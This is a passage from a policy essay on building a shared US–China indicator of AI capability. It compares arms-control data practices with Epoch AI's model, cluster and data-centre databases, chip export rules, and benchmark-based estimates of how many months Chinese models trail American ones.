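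Suppose SIPRI values a new fighter at 50 million TIV (an invented figure). A country that receives 12 new fighters is credited with 600 million. If it receives 12 used ones, the total is 240 million, or 396 million if the seller modernised them first. These totals are the same if the fighters are a gift. SIPRI warns against treating TIV as dollars. It usually compares five-year periods because one large delivery can distort a single year.

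SIPRI also estimates military spending, which allows the most direct comparison with an official Chinese figure. China's defence budget for 2024 was 1.67 trillion yuan, about $230 billion, while SIPRI estimated Chinese military spending at $314 billion. SIPRI starts with the official budget and adds items that China funds separately, such as the paramilitary police, the coast guard, payments to retired soldiers and some military research. Most of these appear elsewhere in China's public accounts. SIPRI counts them as military spending under a definition it applies to every country, so both figures could be accurate.

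In 2021 SIPRI cut its estimate of China's 2019 military spending from $261 billion to $240 billion solely because it had revised its method. The Pentagon's estimates are higher and less precise. Its 2024 report on the Chinese military said that Beijing spends 40% to 90% more than it announces.

Most of this doesn't matter for judging whether Chinese military spending is rising. SIPRI's estimate was about 37% above the official figure in 2019 and about 36% above it in 2024, so the two series grew at almost the same rate. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because SIPRI builds its estimate on the official figure and would miss spending that China hides completely. An AI indicator with similar limits could still be useful, because each government could reject the other's figure for the level of capability and still accept that the gap was widening or narrowing.

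SIPRI doesn't need anyone's permission to publish its military spending estimates, so no quarrel between governments has ended the series. But Beijing can also ignore them. China still defends its official budget as the correct figure. Others use SIPRI's number when they discuss China, but China and its rivals don't use it with each other.

### Instruments that rivals share

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, and the countries that signed it agreed to share the measuring equipment. The treaty's preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of stations. Most detect vibrations in the ground, the oceans or the air, and others detect radioactive particles and gases. According to the CTBTO (2026), 307 of a planned 337 facilities are certified.

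Host countries operate the stations, but the readings go to a common data centre. According to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre* page, the data belong to the member states, which receive both the raw recordings and the centre's analysis. Each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test, and the organisation trains scientists so that every signatory can do this. Governments that can't interpret the data have to trust someone else's interpretation, so the training matters for acceptance.

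The CTBTO's monitoring network has detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. More than 100 stations contributed to the analysis of the largest, in September 2017, according to the CTBTO (2017), so no single country could have hidden the signal by switching off its own stations.

A country can still withhold data from a shared monitoring network. On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian missile test site raised radiation levels nearby, and some of Russia's seven particle detectors then stopped sending data (Webb 2019, *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*). Russia's deputy foreign minister said that sharing the readings was voluntary. A CTBTO spokesperson confirmed to ABC News that it was "not binding", in part because the test-ban treaty is not yet in force. At least two stations later came back online and began sending the missing readings, but the gap had already raised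 suspicion because observers knew which stations should have been transmitting.

In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. Their evidence included a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded by a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles away. Christopher Yeaw of the State Department said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. China called the accusation groundless. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring institute, told NPR in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that the pattern of waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from one station, so he could neither confirm nor deny a test.

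The CTBTO took a position between those of the two governments. On 6 February it said that its network had not detected an event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Eleven days later it confirmed two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and said it could not determine their cause with confidence from those data alone. The network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, and these events were far below that. The treaty provides for ways to investigate smaller explosions, but only once it is in force, which requires ratification by nine more countries, including China and the United States.

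The shared network narrowed the dispute without ending it. Officials and independent scientists disagreed about what had caused one small signal, but nobody had to take either government's word that the signal existed, whereas the two alliances in Vienna had argued about whose totals were real. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026), an outside seismologist, re-examined that day's seismic records by comparing the shapes of waves. The CTBTO had also said in advance what its instruments could not detect. In September the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its own ability to detect small nuclear tests, The Straits Times reported.

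### Applying this to AI

Missile counts are useful because missile forces change slowly. Between September 2022 and March 2023, the American total of deployed warheads fell from 1,420 to 1,419, so six-month-old data would have been off by one warhead. AI models can improve noticeably within a month. If Treasury Secretary Bessent was right that the American lead is only three to six months, data exchanged twice a year could be out of date by the entire lead it was supposed to measure. Notifications between exchanges would help, as they did under New START, but someone would have to define which changes require one.

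That definition would reopen the argument over the SS-25. Developers update models under the same name, and a model with unchanged parameters can do more when its developer gives it better tools or lets it work for longer, so the two countries could disagree about what counts as a new model. They could follow New START's treatment of bombers by choosing a simple rule, such as scoring every model on the same test with the same tools, and admitting that it undercounts. The scores would allow fair comparisons between the two countries, but they would be a poor guide to the most a model can do when someone tries hard.

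Checking would be even harder, since the equivalent of opening a missile's nose would require access to a company's computers. For open-weight models, scientists could build something closer to the test-ban network. Testers in both countries could run the same questions on the same models and share every answer, and each government could do its own analysis. But a nuclear explosion shakes the ground whether or not the country responsible wants it to, while a company can keep a model secret. The network would miss secret models, much as the test-ban network can miss explosions below 500 tonnes.

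Yazov wanted honest figures because he was convinced that the West already knew the real ones. That reason is weaker for AI if a government knows its rival cannot see inside its laboratories, because it then has less to fear from understating what those laboratories have built. In an AI exchange, governments are therefore likely to be most honest about whatever the other side can already estimate.

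Chips and data centres are harder to count than missiles but easier to count than software. A large data centre, like a missile silo, is visible in satellite images, takes months or years to build and stays in one place. But the chips inside can be replaced, and newer ones are much faster, so a simple count soon becomes misleading. A register would need to weight chips by speed, much as SIPRI weights weapons. If a country had 100,000 older chips and 50,000 newer ones, each three times as fast, it would have 150,000 chips but the equivalent of 250,000 older ones. Experts would disagree about the weights, because a chip's advantage depends on the task, but they could at least publish them. Neither count would show whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

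A register of chip sales modelled on the UN Register would have two problems with China. Because it would record trade, it would include the American-designed chips that China imports but miss the chips that Chinese companies make at home. It would cover a shrinking share of China's chips as export controls push the country towards its own. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so listing the country of origin would also raise the question of Taiwan's status, which kept China out of the UN Register for nine years. A register of chips installed in each country, whatever their origin, would not need to list where they were made.

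## Independent databases of models, chips and data centres

The United States and China have no shared register of the AI chips installed in each country, but outsiders have built rough versions from public sources. The most widely used come from Epoch AI, founded in 2021, which describes itself as an independent nonprofit research institute. It publishes databases of AI models, computing clusters and data centres, which are free to download and reuse with credit. As with SIPRI's figures on arms, Epoch can compile them without any government's permission. The three databases mostly describe inputs, but Epoch also combines test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

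### What the databases record

A row in Epoch AI's model database gives a model's name, developer, country and release date. Where Epoch can find or estimate them, it adds the number of parameters, the chips used and the training compute, with notes on how it reached each figure. The database lists 3,731 models but has a training compute figure for only 1,429 of them.

Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* lists groups of specialised chips connected so that they can work on one job. Each row gives the cluster's owner, the number and type of chips, their combined speed, the power they need and the date they began operating. A separate label shows how likely the cluster is to exist roughly as described.

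| Database | One row describes | Main sources | "Country" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | One AI model | Papers, technical reports, announcements | Where the developer is based |
| Clusters | One group of chips at one date | News, press releases, papers, lists of supercomputers | Where the chips are |
| Data centres | One site | Satellite images, permits, company statements | Where the site is |

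To find clusters, Epoch's staff searched Google for terms like "GPU cluster" and used an OpenAI language model to extract the names of systems from the articles. They added public lists of supercomputers and websites that rent out chips, then researched each candidate by hand, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*. This method relies on public information, so it often misses companies that say nothing about their chips.

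Epoch AI weights chips by speed and gives totals in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee has 37,632 AMD chips, which Epoch counts as 7,283 H100-equivalents. The conversion ignores differences in memory and in the connections between chips, and Epoch tells readers to treat the result as more of a "sense" than a precise measurement.

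Epoch's model and cluster databases each have a sensible rule for assigning a country, but combining their data can mislead. Suppose a company in Beijing trains a model on chips it rents in Malaysia. The model database would list the model as Chinese, and the cluster database would list the chips as Malaysian. Anyone who divided the number of Chinese models by the number of chips listed under China would then underestimate how much computing power Chinese developers need.

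National totals also depend on which models are included. Epoch AI keeps a shorter list of "notable" models, which qualify by being highly cited, expensive to train, widely used, the best at something or historically important. Chinese models have been less likely to qualify, so Epoch AI used the longer list when it studied the growth of Chinese training compute. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2017* (2025) counts only models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. It assigns each model to the country of the main organisation the model's authors work for.

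Epoch's documentation still has small inconsistencies. It has defined a "frontier" model as one of the top five by training compute at release, but Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) uses the top ten. This changes a filter and none of the underlying figures, but a government that wanted to discredit the database could exaggerate the importance of the difference.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

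If a developer publishes its training compute, Epoch records that figure. Otherwise it estimates, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out two main methods. The one it prefers is to count the operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To process one token, the computer does roughly two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. If the developer goes through the training text several times, the tokens count each time.

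DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the count is:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch lists 3.4 × 10²⁴, about 3% more. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10²⁵, 18 times too high.

The other method starts from the hardware. It multiplies chip time by the chips' peak speed and by utilisation, the share of that peak speed that goes into training. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory and from each other, so utilisation in large training runs is typically 30–50%.

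DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure is based on 2.8 million chip-hours on the Nvidia H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. An H800 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so 2.8 million hours (about 10¹⁰ seconds) at full speed would give about 10²⁵ operations. The count of 3.3 × 10²⁴ is 33% of that, so the two methods agree well.

However, the agreement depends on the number format. DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit numbers but which the chip processes twice as fast. Measured against the 8-bit peak speed, utilisation was only about 17%. An analyst who knew the chip-hours but not the token count, and assumed 30–50% utilisation, would estimate 3–5 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the 16-bit speed and 6–10 × 10²⁴ using the 8-bit speed. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can because this avoids such guesses.

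Epoch's notes on Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 show both calculations. The estimate from hardware, assuming 40% utilisation, is 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, and the estimate from the operation count is 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The gap of about 9% is much smaller than the differences between generations of models.

DeepSeek reported both figures itself, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are true. Anyone can download the model and count its parameters, but nobody outside the company can count the tokens it was trained on or the hours the chips ran. If DeepSeek had reported one million chip-hours instead of 2.8 million, the implied utilisation would have been an implausible 92% at the 16-bit speed but a normal-looking 46% at the 8-bit speed. A developer could probably understate its chip use by a factor of two or three without it showing up in this calculation.

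### Models whose developers publish nothing

Epoch labels each record by how uncertain its figures are. It expects that, 90% of the time, the true value will be within a factor of 3 of a "Confident" figure, a factor of 10 of a "Likely" one and a factor of about 30 of a "Speculative" one.

These margins are wide. If Epoch labelled its DeepSeek-V3 figure "Confident", the plausible range would be roughly 1.1 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and the bottom of that range is barely above the 10²⁴ limit that Scher and colleagues proposed for a treaty. If the label were "Speculative", the range would be roughly 10²³ to 10²⁶, a thousandfold spread from which a reader could conclude little more than that somebody had trained a large model. Epoch AI's *AI Models* marks speculative figures on its graphs with a small question mark, which a newspaper copying the number could easily leave out.

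OpenAI's GPT-4 is in the speculative category. Epoch based its estimate on second-hand reports that gave a rough idea of the hardware and training time.

When it has no better evidence, Epoch estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute is known, and reads off how much the model probably needed. This is reasonable as a last resort but risky for comparing countries. If a Chinese company found a way to reach the same score with half the compute, the estimate would be about twice the compute it actually used. Epoch reduces the problem by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency. It also warns users not to include these estimates when they study how compute affects scores, because the estimates are derived from scores.

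The evidence about individual models can be better for Chinese models than for American ones. DeepSeek published parameter counts, training tokens and chip-hours, while OpenAI published none of these for GPT-4. For chips, the evidence about the United States can be better.

### National shares of computing power

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, April 2025) uses the cluster data to compare countries. The United States had about 75% of the AI supercomputer performance in the data and China about 15%. Britain, Germany and Japan, which had been strong in traditional supercomputing, had marginal shares.

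These shares cover only the computing power that the researchers could find, which Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* estimates at 10–20% of global performance as of March 2025. Epoch thinks the overall distribution is still broadly representative, and it may be, but the national comparison is sensitive to that assumption. In the sample, the United States has five times as much computing power as China. If the researchers had found 20% of American capacity but only 10% of Chinese capacity, the true ratio would be two and a half to one.

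The independent website Visuals for Humans later tallied 482 clusters from Epoch's file. Its *Compute Power by Geography* gives the United States 77.6% and China 10.8%. The American lead looks larger than in Pilz and colleagues' figures, but I would not read much into a change of a few points in such an incomplete sample.

There is good reason to suspect that Chinese clusters are undercounted, because coverage by American think tanks has reportedly made Chinese organisations less open. After those reports, Epoch began hiding the names of the Chinese systems it knows about and rounding their figures to one significant digit, to protect its public sources. Rounding turns a cluster of 14,900 chips into 10,000 and one of 15,000 into 20,000, so a figure can be off by as much as a third. Trusted researchers can ask for the full data.

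This makes the Chinese entries much less useful as a shared indicator. A reader cannot see which cluster a row describes or look up its source. A Chinese official might be able to tell that the national total was too low, but not which entry was wrong.

Smuggled chips are harder still to track, because neither the smuggler nor the buyer has any reason to announce them. Epoch also publishes a database of chip sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, based on financial reports and analysts' estimates. In January 2026 it put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A smuggled chip should still appear in that total, since Nvidia recorded the sale, but the sales figures would not show that it had ended up in China.

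### Data centres seen from above

In November 2025 Epoch AI launched a database that depends less on company announcements. It tracks the construction and capacity of large AI data centres using satellite images, permits and other open sources, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

A large data centre looks a lot like a warehouse from space, but three features usually give it away. It has rows of cooling equipment outside or on the roof, backup generators lined up beside the building, and an electrical substation nearby. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how researchers get from these to a number of chips:

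1. They count the cooling units and their fans, then use the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat the units can remove.
2. They convert the cooling capacity into the electrical power available to the computers, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat.
3. They work out which chips the owner probably installed, from its known purchases and the opening date, and divide the power by what each chip and its share of the server needs.

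At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each. Its model put their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. Such close agreement is unusual. Epoch thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Based on a manufacturer's specifications, actual cooling capacity could in principle differ from the model's estimate by a factor of two.

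Permits help because local governments publish them. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the generators and their capacity. Epoch had six sources on power at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

Epoch once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it applied its model for cooling towers to a different kind of cooler. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, though they can hold tens of thousands of chips.

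Epoch AI's *Data Centers* puts the total power capacity of 99 tracked sites at 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Epoch estimates that the database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%. Coverage for clusters in early 2025 was much lower, at 10–20%. But most of the sites in *Data Centers* are in the United States, and Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad to balance its coverage. Country totals would therefore partly reflect where Epoch looked for sites.

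Epoch AI's method works in China. Its *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for its computers and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch projects 351 megawatts and 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. The site now has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch's *AI data centers*.

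The estimate depends heavily on which chips the data centre uses. Epoch thinks they are Huawei's own Ascend 910B and 910C. If the same 170 megawatts powered Nvidia H100s, Epoch's formula would give about 117,000 chips, which is 45% more computing capacity than it estimates now, and the building would look the same. Satellite images show power capacity fairly well, so a rival could accept Epoch's power estimate but dispute its estimate of computing capacity in H100-equivalents.

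### Chips that China rents abroad

A satellite image also can't show who is using a data centre. Epoch says it sometimes doesn't know who the user is, even when it has analysed the building perfectly, because companies often keep their rental deals secret. This matters most for data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

In the early 2020s the United States restricted sales of its best chips to China, and imports of those chips by Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose sharply. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips but, it seemed, could rent time on them elsewhere. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says that researchers have a reasonably good idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but that cloud companies do not publish how much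 computing they rent to Chinese customers. Its author knows of no company that reports this to the American government.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on 16 November 2026 to control remote access to advanced AI chips. Until then, its general guidance had been that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters to seek licences but still let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they had.

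Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on the chips' peak speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that this limit is about 750 H100s. The rule also covers companies from other countries on an American arms-embargo list, including Russia and Iran.

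That limit is low for a cloud company, but a patient AI developer could work within it. With 750 chips of this kind, it would take about five months to use the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3. The rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, but a Chinese company could still train a substantial model under the limit without anyone having to apply for a licence.

Under the rule, a company counts as Chinese if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in China. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese, wherever its chips are. Epoch's cluster database would assign the same chips to the country where they are installed. A shared indicator should probably count chips both by location, which shows where they could be seized or switched off, and by the owner's nationality, which shows who can train models with them.

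The rule may eventually make the second figure easier to calculate, at least for the US government. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists its requirements. Exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers. Data centres that already rent out more than the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too. Chips for American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt, but shipments must be reported to BIS every month, with the quantity, performance and final destination of each. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule covers exports to the United Arab Emirates.

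These reports go to the American government, so they would help build a shared indicator only if BIS published totals. Malaysia could be another source. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If Malaysia published those figures, China and the United States would both have access to data that neither had produced.

The rule could also make information scarcer. BIS now argues that renting this computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, so data centre operators that did so openly in 2025 have a good reason not to discuss it now.

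### Who could check the figures, and who could correct them

The American and Chinese governments can each check some of Epoch's figures independently. Both could use their own satellites to count the cooling units at Abilene or Horinger. China can check American sites more easily than the United States can check Chinese ones, because American local governments put so many permits online. Neither government can check from abroad how many tokens a developer used, how long its chips ran or whose work a rented data centre is doing.

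Epoch makes much of this checking possible by publishing its formulas, data and notes on each model. Alternatives are often private. The Federation of American Scientists notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that SemiAnalysis sells a similar data-centre model to companies and does not make it public. The Federation also found that Epoch's published method did not explain in detail how to interpret satellite images, so two analysts might count different numbers of cooling units in the same photograph.

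To guide policy, some American analysts want figures that only a government could compel companies to disclose. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China is using computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. It offers its own estimate partly in case the American government has no credible secret one.

Epoch asks anyone who finds a mistake to report it by email. A Chinese ministry could do that as easily as a student could, but Epoch would decide whether the correction was right. The ministry would also need evidence, and it might want to keep evidence about a cluster's real size secret. A Chinese company that fears tighter export controls might be happy to leave a low estimate uncorrected, just as Soviet officials in SALT had no reason to object to a low count of their silos.

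A Chinese official might also doubt Epoch's independence. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, has been one of its main funders. Epoch also sells custom research and advice. OpenAI paid it to create FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI, and Epoch did not make that funding clear when it first announced the test. None of this shows that Epoch's chip or compute figures are biased, and its open methods make bias easier to catch, but a ministry could still cite these ties as a reason to reject an unwelcome figure.

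The data's licence offers a way round this. A Chinese institute could download the model database, correct the entries it thought were wrong, explain its reasons and publish its own version, as long as it credited Epoch. Readers could then compare the two row by row. For training compute, where a "Confident" figure can still be off by a factor of three, many of the disagreements might be smaller than Epoch's own margin of error.

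## Tests that compare the best American and Chinese models

Testers can compare countries more directly than chip databases do by giving American and Chinese models the same questions and converting the results into a capability lag in months. In May 2026 CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. Both sets of scores could be accurate, because the lag depends on which tests people choose, how they run them and how they convert scores into time.

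### From many answers to one score

CAISI's tests cover cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It published V4's results on nine benchmarks, but its overall scores drew on 16 benchmarks and 35 models. Averaging the percentages would not work well, since some benchmarks are much harder than others and older models may have no results on the newer ones.

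CAISI gets round this with a method inspired by Item Response Theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts the difference θ − δ into this probability. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 88% if θ is 2 higher than δ and 12% if it is 2 lower.

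Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so CAISI fits the values that best explain a large grid of right and wrong answers. A task that even strong models fail gets a high δ, so a low percentage on a hard test doesn't count unfairly against a model. CAISI weights the five domains equally, as well as the benchmarks within each domain. ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test among the nine, therefore carries about as much weight as the three mathematics tests together.

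CAISI reports capability on a scale like the one for chess ratings, on which every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success on a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model with a 75% chance of success has odds of 3. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task are about 14 times V4's (10^(460/400)).

Fourteenfold odds can look like a huge gap or almost none, depending on the task:

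| V4's chance of solving the task | GPT-5.5's chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 51 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 97% | 99.8% | 3 points |

The formula assumes that each model has one general ability, which is a simplification. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one of the mathematics contests, but V4 scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2 and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. Still, an explicit formula is easier to criticise than an unexplained average. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, which houses CAISI, argue that explicit statistical models make AI testing more accurate, in part because they estimate each question's difficulty.

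### From a score to a number of months

To estimate V4's lag from its score of 800, CAISI looked for an American model with similar results and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before V4. By February 2026 Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 999, meaning its odds of success were about three times V4's. CAISI also drew a trend line through each country's best models, and the American line was roughly eight months ahead.

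V4's score has a margin of error of ±28 points. The American frontier rose from about 800 to 1260 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or roughly 58 points a month, so 28 points equals about two weeks of progress. But that margin covers only the uncertainty in the score on this set of tests, and using a different set can change the estimated gap by several months.

Epoch AI also uses IRT to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). CAISI's version of IRT assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. The blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Epoch instead estimates a slope for each benchmark, which is how fast scores rise as capability rises.

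For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score and calculates how long ago the leading American model was at that level, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. This lag averaged seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

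With this method, the lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, then drops. V4's eight-month lag would have grown to about ten months by mid-June 2026, when the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5 at V4's release, when the lag is smallest, while Epoch's average also includes the days between releases. A shared indicator would need a rule for when to measure the lag, or each government could pick the date that suited it.

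Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. This roughly compares China with the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The average gap was eight ECI points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out about eight months apart. The four-month lag and the eight-point gap can both be right if American progress comes in jumps. When an American company releases a much stronger model, the gap in points widens immediately, but the gap in months grows only as time passes without a Chinese model matching it.

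Later estimates of the gap are somewhat larger. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch's Alexander Barry finds that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scores as well on a cybersecurity version of the index as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that, across dozens of tests, China's best models now score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier.

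All these lags are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago American models reached the current Chinese level. An official deciding how much time there is for safety work may care more about the forward-looking lag, the time China will need to match today's best American model. scaling01 estimated both for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. On a preliminary ECI score that scaling01 calculated, K3 was about five to six months behind. But if the Chinese trend continued, Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, until March 2027, a forward lag of 11 months. The forward lag is much less certain than the backward one because it depends on extrapolation and on an estimated score for Mythos.

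### The estimates side by side

The British government's testing body, UK AISI, measures the lag only in cybersecurity. Its earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which UK AISI published in mid-2026 using its own measurements, reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

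Stanford University's AI Index found that Anthropic's top model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026, and Business Today (2026) quotes its conclusion that the gap "has effectively closed". The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, found in October that the top Chinese models were 3% behind on LiveBench, a public ranking.

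| Source | Comparison | Tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 with American models | Five domains, some tests held out | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, as CAISI reads its results | DeepSeek V4 with American models | Chosen by DeepSeek | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best Chinese with best American | ECI | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Best open-weight with best closed | ECI | 4 months on average |
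| UK AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 with closed models | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Stanford, March 2026 | Best Chinese with best American | Leaderboard | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | Best Chinese with best American | LiveBench | 3% |

Officials can use this table to support quite different policies. Treasury Secretary Bessent's estimate of a three-to-six-month American lead fits the British figure best. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, put it at six to nine months, according to 80,000 Hours, and concluded that "every month counts". Someone who reads only the Stanford figure might conclude that the United States no longer has a lead.

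### Why percentages and months disagree

Much of the contrast between the 2.7% and eight-month gaps comes from measuring them in different units. On a test that V4 passes 97% of the time, a fourteenfold advantage in odds adds only three percentage points. The same effect appears in CAISI's own results, where GPT-5.5 led V4 by no more than three points on the three mathematics contests but by 34 points on PortBench, in which models rewrite software in a different programming language. Adding more easy tests to a ranking's average would make the two countries look closer without any change in the models.

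A percentage gap also needs a scale with a meaningful zero, which ratings lack. A model that solves 40 questions has solved half as many as one that solves 80. V4's rating of 800 is 37% below GPT-5.5's 1260, but if CAISI had added 1,000 points to every rating, V4 would be 20% behind, with the same odds on every task. Some press coverage mixes units. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compares a gap of 2.7% with one of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The gap probably shrank a great deal, but those two figures alone cannot show by how much.

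On LiveBench, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, which was 2.3 points (about 3%) below the 83.4 scored by Anthropic's best model. To convert this gap into a time lag, we would need to know when an American model first scored 81.1, which could have been a month or a year earlier. In September only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese, so many American models scored close to the leader.

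The methods behind rankings also change. In July, Kimi K3 was third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. By late 2026 the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis added tests on which Chinese models did worse, and American companies released stronger models. Measuring how far China had slipped would require separating these two causes. The same article includes a prediction that the lag could reach nine months if American export controls hurt Chinese companies and it becomes harder for them to train on the output of American models.

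### Which questions, and how long the models get

DeepSeek's estimate of two months and CAISI's of eight differ mostly in which skills they count. On the five science and mathematics benchmarks, V4 did about as well as, or slightly better than, Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months old. On the other four, which cover software, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, Opus 4.6 was ahead by 5 to 17 points. Someone who cared only about science and mathematics could reasonably agree with DeepSeek.

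Kimi K3 shows the same effect. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent (carrying out a task step by step with tools), and that none tested cybersecurity or the handling of very long texts. scaling01 estimated K3's lag at about one and a half months on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short programming problems. The equivalent estimate on the ECI was over five months. Both estimates date from the days just after the launch and could have changed as more results arrived.

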